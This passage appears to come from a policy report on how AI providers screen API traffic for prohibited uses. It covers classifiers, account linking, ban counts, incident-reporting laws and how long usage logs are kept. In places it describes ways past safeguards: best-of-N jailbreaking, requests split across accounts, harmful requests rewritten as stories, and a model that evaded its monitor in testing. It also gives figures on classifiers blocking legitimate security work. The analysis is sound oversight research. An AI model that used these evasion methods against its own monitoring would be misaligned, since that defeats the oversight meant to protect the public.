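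The evidence for the experiments is anonymous testimony, but Microsoft confirmed the more important point about the terms. The Pentagon's contract was with Microsoft, so someone who read only OpenAI's policy would have mistaken any Pentagon use for a breach. To judge such a case, an examiner needs both the customer's agreement with the seller and the seller's agreement with the developer. A developer that wants its restriction to apply after resale has to require the seller to include it in customers' contracts.

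### What cloud companies must tell the US government

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The proposal covered infrastructure services, where customers rent servers to run their own software. It would probably not have covered a company that only lets customers send requests to its own model.

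Each cloud company would have had to certify its checks every year, list its foreign resellers and count the foreign accounts whose holders it had not verified. It would also have had to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The report would have included the names of the customer and its ultimate owners, payment details, internet addresses, the expected amount of computation and the training dates. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not require the report to state the model's intended purpose, and the reporting duty did not cover running a finished model.

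Some respondents to the earlier consultation had warned that malicious actors would evade identity checks. Anthropic's account of the proxy networks supports this warning, although checks on resellers would have made such networks harder to run. The proposal does not appear to have become law. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025, and that March the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed.

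A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Until then, the bureau had advised that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A separate rule from January 2026 already required applicants for some chip export licences to confirm that no prohibited party would get remote access (Mayer Brown, 2026).

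Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will offer a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule depends on the customer's ultimate parent, not just the direct customer, and also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include such companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the data centre will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

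Most of these duties concern who receives computing power, but one depends on what it is used for. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), companies need no licence for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but they must report that they are relying on this exception. The government therefore receives reports about a use it considers harmless. The threshold is also far too high to catch small but dangerous uses.

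### Incident reports

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply to model developers and usually require a report only when there is harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

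New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires incident reports for the most capable models. The code's reporting deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

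A customer who asks for help with a pathogen and is refused has caused no harm, so the attempt alone would not normally trigger a report under these rules. A successful attack might trigger one if the developer learned that its model had contributed. Learning this could be difficult on a service such as Bedrock, where the developer may never see the prompts. Military targeting is the least likely of the three test cases to be reported, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

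| Duty | Subject | Must the company report what customers use a model for? |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, January 2024 (apparently never adopted) | Customer identity and training | No |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Customer identity, training and supply of models | Only when relying on the recommender-system exception |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents, and risks from the developer's own internal use | Only as part of explaining an incident |
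| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents | Only as part of explaining an incident |
| EU code of practice | Incidents and risk management | Only as part of explaining an incident |

The US duty to report child sexual abuse imagery is closer to a duty to report end use, because a company must report what it finds in a customer's files even if no incident follows. This duty works because the material itself is illegal. Legislators could write a comparable duty for explicit requests to build biological weapons. Unauthorised cyber operations would be harder to cover, because a company can rarely tell from its logs whether an operation was authorised.

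## Detecting prohibited use in API traffic

A provider that has checked a customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer will ask for. To find out, it has to examine the traffic. No company can employ enough people to read all of it, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use classifiers to narrow it down. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything, and a stronger one examines what the first one flags. Investigators then link related accounts and review the most worrying cases, and the provider may then suspend accounts or alert the authorities.

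### Automated screening

The screen that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

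Anthropic's probe scores the answer as the model writes it. One odd word could trigger a false alarm, so Anthropic averages the scores over neighbouring tokens. When the average passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, runs on the question and answer together. It uses both because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the second classifier at 45 per cent.

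In December 2025, Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. An earlier version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Anthropic estimates the new version adds roughly 1 per cent.

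Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tested a slightly different arrangement for cyber misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. This made fewer errors than having Gemini 2.5 Flash read every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into its public Gemini products.

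According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs this model asynchronously because reasoning takes time. The customer may then receive the answer before the check finishes, in which case OpenAI can detect misuse but not prevent it.

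In all these systems, conversations that the first classifier wrongly passes never reach the stronger second classifier. An examiner should therefore ask for the detection rate of the whole system, because the second classifier's rate alone excludes whatever the first one missed.

### Measured performance

Published results differ in what they measure, and companies usually test their own systems. The table gives results with both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

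| System | Tested by | Test set | Harmful requests stopped or flagged | Harmless requests stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, with the model's own refusals | Anthropic | 10,000 synthetic attempts to evade safeguards; real traffic for false alarms | 95.6% | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | SecureBio | Biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% |
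| Google's selected cyber probe | Google | Short attack requests; ordinary coding requests | 91.4% | 0.7% |
| Google's selected cyber probe | Google | Attacks developed over several messages; harmless security conversations | 73.8% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a cyber classifier | Google | Short attack requests; ordinary coding requests | 91.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a cyber classifier | Google | Attacks developed over several messages; harmless security conversations | 86.5% | 19.7% |

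In Google's tests, the probe's performance depended heavily on the test set. It did well on short, explicit requests but missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages and 42 per cent of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Google set its thresholds to spare ordinary users, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A provider could catch more attacks with the same probe by accepting more false alarms.

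The Astra result is the only one in the table from an outside tester. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, counted a request as stopped if it was blocked outright or if the answer avoided giving substantive help. It found Astra stricter than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which stopped 66.2 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe biology prompts even without the additional classifiers. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong, but it is a good reason to check who chose the questions before relying on a percentage.

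Anthropic reports that testers of its newer system found one serious weakness over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, meaning a method that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of them found a method that worked on all eight. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid testing programme did find such methods for an intermediate version of the system. This kind of testing gives a good idea of the effort an attacker needs, but it doesn't measure what share of real misuse the system catches.

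Ready-made classifiers can perform far worse on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two products designed to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to hijack a model. One wrongly flagged only 4.2 per cent of harmless prompts but caught none of the harmful requests. The other caught 99.8 per cent of malicious prompts but wrongly flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless ones. The first product was designed to detect injections rather than requests for harmful help, which partly explains why it caught none of those requests, but it also missed 92 per cent of the injections hidden in outside material.

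The same paper used a general-purpose language model to look for these hidden injections. Depending on the wording of its instructions, the model caught between 11 and 93 per cent of them, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.4 to 18.9 per cent. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a provider "uses a classifier" unless they also know the model's name, instructions and threshold.

### Ten prohibited conversations in 100 million

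Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent users if prohibited requests are rare enough. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

- True hits: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

About one in 10,500 flagged conversations involves prohibited use. At three minutes each, reviewing a day's 100,000 flags would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts.

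Suppose instead that the provider can review about 100 conversations a day. A second classifier then has to pass on no more than about 90 of the 100,000 false alarms, or 0.09 per cent. If it also keeps 90 per cent of the true hits, the reviewers receive about 90 false alarms and 8.6 prohibited conversations a day. Roughly one in 12 of the conversations they review is then prohibited, which makes the work manageable, but the two stages together catch 85.5 per cent of prohibited conversations, compared with 95 per cent for the first stage alone.

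The second classifier's target is much harder to meet than the first one's similar target of 0.1 per cent, because the first classifier has already flagged every conversation the second one receives. The harmless conversations that reach it include biology homework and security training exercises, but few recipes or holiday plans. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary coding requests but 14.1 per cent of short, harmless security questions. At a rate of 14.1 per cent, the second stage would still leave about 14,000 false alarms a day.

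At the rates in Anthropic's December trial, the probe would send 5.5 million of 100 million conversations to the second classifier, which would flag 50,000. The second classifier would clear more than 99 per cent of the conversations it received, but the reviewers in this example would still have 500 times too many cases.

A provider can tolerate 50,000 flags a day if they only block answers, because most of the people affected will rephrase the question or give up, but it can't investigate that many people. When a company says that it monitors all traffic for biological weapons, an examiner should find out how many flags lead to a block and how many go to a human reviewer.

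### Linking accounts and reviewing them

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss harmful work that a customer has split up. The operators of the espionage campaign GTG-1002 split up their requests to Claude in this way in 2025. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI considers a user who combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

Counting flags by account helps with the simpler cases. Suppose an innocent user has 100 conversations a month, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. In a month, that user has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one flag but only a 0.015 per cent chance of three or more. Suppose another user makes five prohibited requests, each with a 57.5 per cent chance of detection, the Google probe's rate for attacks rewritten as stories. That user has a 64 per cent chance of at least three flags. A provider that investigates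 only after the third flag could therefore ignore nearly all innocent users and still find most persistent offenders.

In practice the gain is smaller, because false alarms aren't independent. A virologist may trigger the classifier every working day, while most other users never do. A rule based on repeated flags will therefore pick out many legitimate specialists, and someone has to review their activity. The rule also fails if an offender uses each account only once or twice, unless the provider can connect the accounts.

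Shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped Anthropic connect the accounts in its distillation case. Investigators also use information from outside the provider's logs. In one of OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) case studies, someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. OpenAI tied another group of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals after seeing the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In a third case, technical traces matched a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. These outside links are more persuasive than a classifier score, but the provider can make them only if the offender left traces elsewhere and somebody found them.

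A reviewer who sees several conversations together may learn the user's purpose from ordinary requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation in which users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, help with spreadsheets, and edits to internal work reports. The reports revealed some of the network's security precautions. A classifier for dangerous subjects would have been unlikely to flag a request to edit a report.

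OpenAI uses further automated tools and, "in certain cases", people to review accounts that cross a risk threshold. These checks use a range of signals about the account's behaviour, including repeated attempts to get prohibited help. Human review is the most expensive stage per case and the most intrusive. It also depends on stored text, so a reviewer can do much less if the provider has already deleted the conversation.

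Depending on what it finds, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. If the account belongs to a software firm that labels requests by user, OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the firm's other users. Without these optional labels, OpenAI must either tolerate the misuse or penalise the whole firm, unless the firm helps find the user.

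The provider may also tell other companies or the authorities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI later sent information to industry partners and authorities. Reports of child sexual abuse material are much more routine. Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file's digital fingerprint with that of known material.

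### Biological weapons, cyber operations and military targeting

Classifiers are best suited to detecting requests for help with biological weapons, because the dangerous subject matter is fairly narrow and few customers need it. A provider can block a whole category of laboratory help and make exceptions for approved institutions. Some researchers will lose useful answers, but the classifier can work without inferring users' intent.

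Anthropic's cyber probes for its Mythos Preview model sort activity into three groups, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. The first group covers activity with almost no harmless use, such as developing a computer worm. The second includes writing code that exploits a flaw, which has some legitimate uses, and the third includes finding flaws, which is often legitimate. A classifier can block the first group based on the text alone, but whether activity in the other two is legitimate depends on what the user is authorised to do.

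OpenAI addresses this problem with vetted access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept attack code under the standard safeguards, but 92 per cent with the settings for vetted Daybreak Blue customers. The standard safeguards therefore stop a great deal of legitimate defensive work. Anthropic makes a similar trade-off for Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) says that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses while the company works on their accuracy. The model's own judgement is a weak substitute for the classifiers, since the underlying model is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

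An AI agent can also attack a network without being asked to. To address this risk, OpenAI added a separate monitor to Astra that reads the model's written reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each request but can't link them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded.

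Military targeting is the hardest prohibited use for a classifier to detect. The subject screen in Astra's misuse monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a request to identify vehicles in a photograph would not normally reach the safety reasoner. Adding military subjects to the screen would help find an unauthorised customer, such as an armed group using a commercial account. It would be little help in detecting misuse by an air force that is allowed to use the model for intelligence analysis but not for targeting, because nearly all of the air force's traffic would be military.

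Suppose an air force unit sends 10,000 photographs a day to an AI model and uses the answers to 500 of them to choose targets. The requests all use the same wording, and the officers choose the targets later in another system. If a classifier flags 5 per cent of the requests, it will on average flag 25 of the 500 that led to targeting and 475 of the other 9,500. Five per cent of the flagged requests involve targeting, the same share as in all the traffic, so the classifier does no better than picking requests at random. More computing power or a better-trained classifier would not change this, because the information that separates the two uses isn't in the text. A classifier could help only if some officers stated the purpose in their requests, or if the model had access to the system that holds the strike list.

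### Counts of banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January 2026 edition. In the first half of 2026 the number rose to 11.4 million, nearly eight times the total for the previous six months.

The eightfold increase in bans is not a reliable measure of how much misuse grew or how much Anthropic's detection improved. The total includes bans for breaching the usage policy and other terms, such as the rules on where customers may be located. The 2025 page listed only the usage policy as a ground for action, while both 2026 editions list the wider set, so the earlier figure may not be comparable. A proxy network that replaces every banned account can also add thousands of bans without any new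 users. Anthropic doesn't divide the total by type of misuse, so it doesn't show how many bans concerned biological weapons or cyber operations.

Appeals give some indication of mistaken bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11 per cent of the appeals. But most banned users did not appeal. Some presumably knew they had broken the rules, and others may have found it easier to open another account or switch to a competitor.

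OpenAI's threat reports count networks, each of which can contain any number of accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Google's reports also centre on cases. When it announced its February report, Google (2026) said it had disabled accounts associated with the activity described. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Gemini data and Google's investigations of attacks on other organisations. Such reports are useful for learning how offenders work, but the companies choose which cases to publish, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how common misuse is.

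None of these counts includes misuse that the provider missed. A provider that banned 1,000 offenders might have missed ten others or ten thousand. Prohibited requests are too rare for a provider to find these offenders reliably by reviewing a random sample of the conversations its classifiers passed. In the earlier example, the first classifier misses an average of one prohibited conversation every two days. A random sample of 10,000 of a day's conversations would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a missed one.

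Planting test conversations in the traffic would be more practical. If a provider, or preferably an outside tester, sent 200 prohibited requests from ordinary-looking accounts and the system found 150, the detection rate for that kind of request would be about 75 per cent. The result would not cover methods the testers hadn't thought of. Providers could also publish how many of their investigations began with an outside tip, as the Cambodian case did, since their own monitoring had missed some of those cases. Even then, one company's figures would cover only part of the problem, because offenders may use different AI models at different points in an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

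## Keeping usage records long enough to examine them

An investigator can link accounts or read a suspicious conversation only if the provider still has the text. Many providers delete it within one to three months. The victim of a cyberattack may take longer than that to notice the attack, let alone learn that the attacker used an AI model.

### How long companies keep text

How long Anthropic keeps usage records depends on the product and on whether a classifier has flagged the conversation. It normally deletes API customers' prompts and outputs within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). The same limits apply to consumers' flagged chats (*How long do you store my data?*). Anthropic's earlier terms for commercial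 customers allowed it to keep flagged text for only 90 days (*Data input controls and audit*).

Google keeps all text that passes through the Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, it logs prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier finds them suspicious, and it exempts customers that have signed a master agreement instead of accepting the online terms. Google deletes consumers' Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini*. Under Google (2025), however, conversations that human reviewers had read stayed on file for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

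| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Flagged or reviewed content |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer (2025 terms) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if safety or the law requires it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (2025 terms) | As long as the customer's administrator chooses | Longer if the law requires it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no fixed limit |
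| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; a de-identified copy for up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, business applications | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years after human review (2025 terms) |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
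| Most Google models on Google Cloud | No abuse log | Prompts for up to 90 days, with the master-agreement exemption |
| Microsoft Copilot, consumer (2025 terms) | 18 months by default | No separate period |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service (2025 terms) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, most models | None | Up to 30 days for OpenAI's closed models |

The entries marked 2025 may have changed since. Most of the API periods are maximums, so a company that keeps text for "up to 30 days" may delete it after one day. An examiner who will depend on a log should ask for a minimum period. Anthropic sets a 30-day minimum for the models it considers most dangerous.

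### Exceptions to zero data retention

Even under zero data retention, some features store text because they cannot work otherwise. On OpenAI's API, uploaded files and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero retention for ordinary requests. When a request to a model on Google Cloud draws on Google Maps, Google stores the prompt and the answer for 30 days, and customers can't turn this off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Someone checking compliance with a ban on military targeting might well want to read those requests. But Google's terms allow it to use them only to keep the service running reliably, so Google could have the text without being free to search it for misuse.

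"Zero data retention" also means different things at different companies. Google stores prompts to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Google says this meets zero-retention standards for customers with master agreements, because no Google employee may read the logs. An examiner told that a customer had "zero data retention" should still ask whether a log exists and who holds it.

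Location can affect retention too. OpenAI lets customers store data in Europe only if they have one of four special arrangements, two of which keep most content out of its abuse logs. A European customer that stores its data there may therefore leave fewer records than an American one using the default settings.

Anthropic excludes its most capable models from zero retention by default. Its *Covered Models* lists the Mythos and Fable models, including version 5.2 of each since 9 November 2026. One reason is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that software can detect this pattern only when it can examine many requests together.

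As a temporary exception to the exclusion, eligible companies can use the Fable models with zero retention while Anthropic introduces a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring records themselves. Without the exception, AWS blocks any request to a Fable model from an account set to zero retention. If an account without the exception was billed for using Fable 5.2, that is therefore good evidence that a log of the text once existed.

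Customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud with zero retention if OpenAI approves their project. When OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a customer, it can use either "Safety Retention", under which its staff may read content that a classifier flags, or "Private Retention", under which it encrypts the retained content and bars human review unless the law requires it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had zero retention.

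Even when a log exists, establishing who holds the text can be hard. Google Cloud's documentation says customers must share Fable 5 prompts with Anthropic, while Anthropic's page says the data stays in Google's cloud. One of these may be out of date, so an examiner should send a preservation request to both companies.

### Legal and commercial pressure to delete

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the data's purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation does not prescribe a number of days. Article 5 also requires the organisation to collect the data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation).

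Prompts often contain personal data, such as the names in a pasted email or a patient's symptoms. A provider that keeps flagged conversations for two years to investigate misuse can cite a specific purpose. A provider that kept every conversation for ten years in case of an alleged breach would have a much weaker justification. A provider can strengthen its justification by writing the purpose and retention period into the contract, alongside the use restriction, before it collects anything. Removing all identities would take the log outside the GDPR, but the provider could then no longer tell from the log which customer broke the restriction.

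Business customers have their own confidentiality duties. Anthropic developed its new safeguards with more than 100 customers, and many of those in regulated industries found its 30-day rule hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these customers handle privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. If they add another company that stores such data, they may also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

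These customers have considerable bargaining power because they can buy from a competitor. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. By September, Anthropic was offering eligible customers the temporary exception. A provider may therefore struggle to keep records that its competitors don't, unless a law requires them all to.

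### The EU's duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 will require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

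These duties have not started. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already face EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Even then, the duties will help little with the three test cases. Using a general-purpose chatbot to plan a biological weapon or a cyberattack is not in any of the Act's high-risk categories. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes most targeting uses. Article 12 concerns events, so a company could probably comply in many cases with a log that contained no conversation text. The six-month minimum is still a useful precedent for drafters because EU legislators accepted it alongside the GDPR.

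### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also stop a company from deleting records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared that OpenAI was losing evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, because people who used the chatbot to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

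The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI said that it stored the data separately, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that the publishers would not receive it automatically.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had no part in the dispute. Some users asked to join the case, and one argued that the order amounted to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang denied their requests, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from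 certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers later obtained ChatGPT conversations from before the preservation order. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, dated December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. A random, anonymized sample may suit a copyright case, where the question is how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. It would rarely help with a use restriction, because an examiner needs a particular customer's requests.

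The preservation order could save only the records OpenAI still had when the judge signed it, and OpenAI kept none for customers with zero retention. The first practical step for anyone alleging a breach is therefore to ask the provider to preserve the records, even before the evidence is good enough for a formal complaint.

### A complaint that arrives after 90 days

Suppose someone uses a model to help break into a hospital's network on 1 March, and the hospital links the attack to an API account on 30 May, 90 days later. The provider keeps ordinary text for 30 days, so it deleted the conversations around 31 March, though other records may survive.

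| Record | Is it likely to exist on 30 May? | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Account details and identity checks | Yes, in most cases | Who opened the account |
| Billing and token counts | Yes, in most cases, even under zero retention | Which model the account used, when and how much |
| Classifier score | Yes at Anthropic, if a classifier flagged the conversation | That a classifier judged the text suspicious |
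| Flagged text | Yes at Anthropic; on Google Cloud, possibly until that day | What the user asked and, if the log includes outputs, what the model answered |
| Uploaded files and saved conversations | Only if the customer has not deleted them | Part of what the user was working on |
| Customer's own log | Only if the customer kept one | What the user asked, if the log is complete and unaltered |

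If the account normally used 2 million tokens a night and used 40 million on 1 March, the increase could have come from an attack or from a large batch of documents left to run overnight. The hospital would learn more from a count of zero, which would clear that account for that night, though not any other account the customer controlled. A token count is nearly useless for detecting or ruling out work on biological weapons, because that work need not involve an unusual volume of tokens.

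The classifier score helps if it dates from the night of the attack and includes the type of misuse. But nobody can check the score without the text, and most flags for rare offences are false alarms. If there is no score, the classifier may have missed the attack. Keeping flagged text for longer doesn't help with missed attacks, because it preserves only the cases the provider's software has already flagged. Complaints from outside are most useful for the cases the software missed.

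Records of changes to retention settings can also help examiners. On Bedrock, changes made through one of AWS's two interfaces appear in the account's activity log under a different label from ordinary Bedrock events. Chris Farris warned in InfoQ that security tools that watch only the usual label will miss these changes. An examiner who checks both labels may find, for example, that someone switched retention off the day before an attack.

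Keeping logs for longer would preserve the text relevant to more complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all complaints arrive within 90 days of the event, and that half of the remainder arrive in each further 90 days. A 30-day log would then still hold the text for about 21 per cent of complaints (1 − 0.5^(30/90)), a six-month log for 75 per cent, and a two-year log for over 99 per cent.

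Large providers can easily afford to store usage records, at least for text. At 10 kilobytes each, 100 million conversations a day amount to one terabyte, or 365 terabytes a year. At $25 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping a full year's text would cost about $9,000 a month. AI agents and images could multiply that a hundredfold, and a large provider could still afford it. The stronger reasons against keeping records are the damage a leak would do and the loss of customers who would switch to another provider.

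### Alternatives to deleting or keeping everything

A provider could delete the text at once and keep only the metadata for several years. Customers already accept much of this retention because companies need billing records. Google Cloud, for example, still records token counts for OpenAI's models under zero retention. Metadata can show whether an account was active and help an examiner find related accounts. It can't show why someone used a model, so it is enough only for restrictions on who may use a model or how much they may use it.

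A provider could store the text of only the conversations its classifiers flag, which are a very small share of the total. This would be enough to investigate many requests about biological weapons and some cyberattacks. But the stored text would include much innocent work by virologists and security testers, whose conversations would be kept far longer than other users'. It would include almost no military targeting, because classifiers don't recognise it. The provider also could not run a better classifier over old unflagged conversations, or search them for a newly discovered attacker's methods. Adding a random sample of unflagged conversations would help measure what the classifiers miss, but the sample would seldom include the particular conversation in dispute.

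**Encrypted escrow** means storing all the text in encrypted form and opening it only under agreed conditions. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing are similar. In both, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations, and the customer can control the storage or the encryption keys. This arrangement satisfies many confidentiality duties and allows monitoring over a longer period than a single request.

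However, both products depend on the customer being honest. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. That works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone who stole an API key, but if the customer itself is attacking foreign networks, the alert goes to the attacker. OpenAI at least receives the category and severity of each alert, and can act on them. If the customer holds the only decryption key, neither company can read the evidence without the customer's cooperation.

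A neutral keyholder would reduce this problem. Using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the provider, the customer and an independent party could each hold one share of a key, so that opening the log would take any two of them. Suppose the key is the number 7. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The provider receives the point (1, 10), the customer (2, 13) and the independent party (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses *x* = 0 at the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals no partial information about the key.

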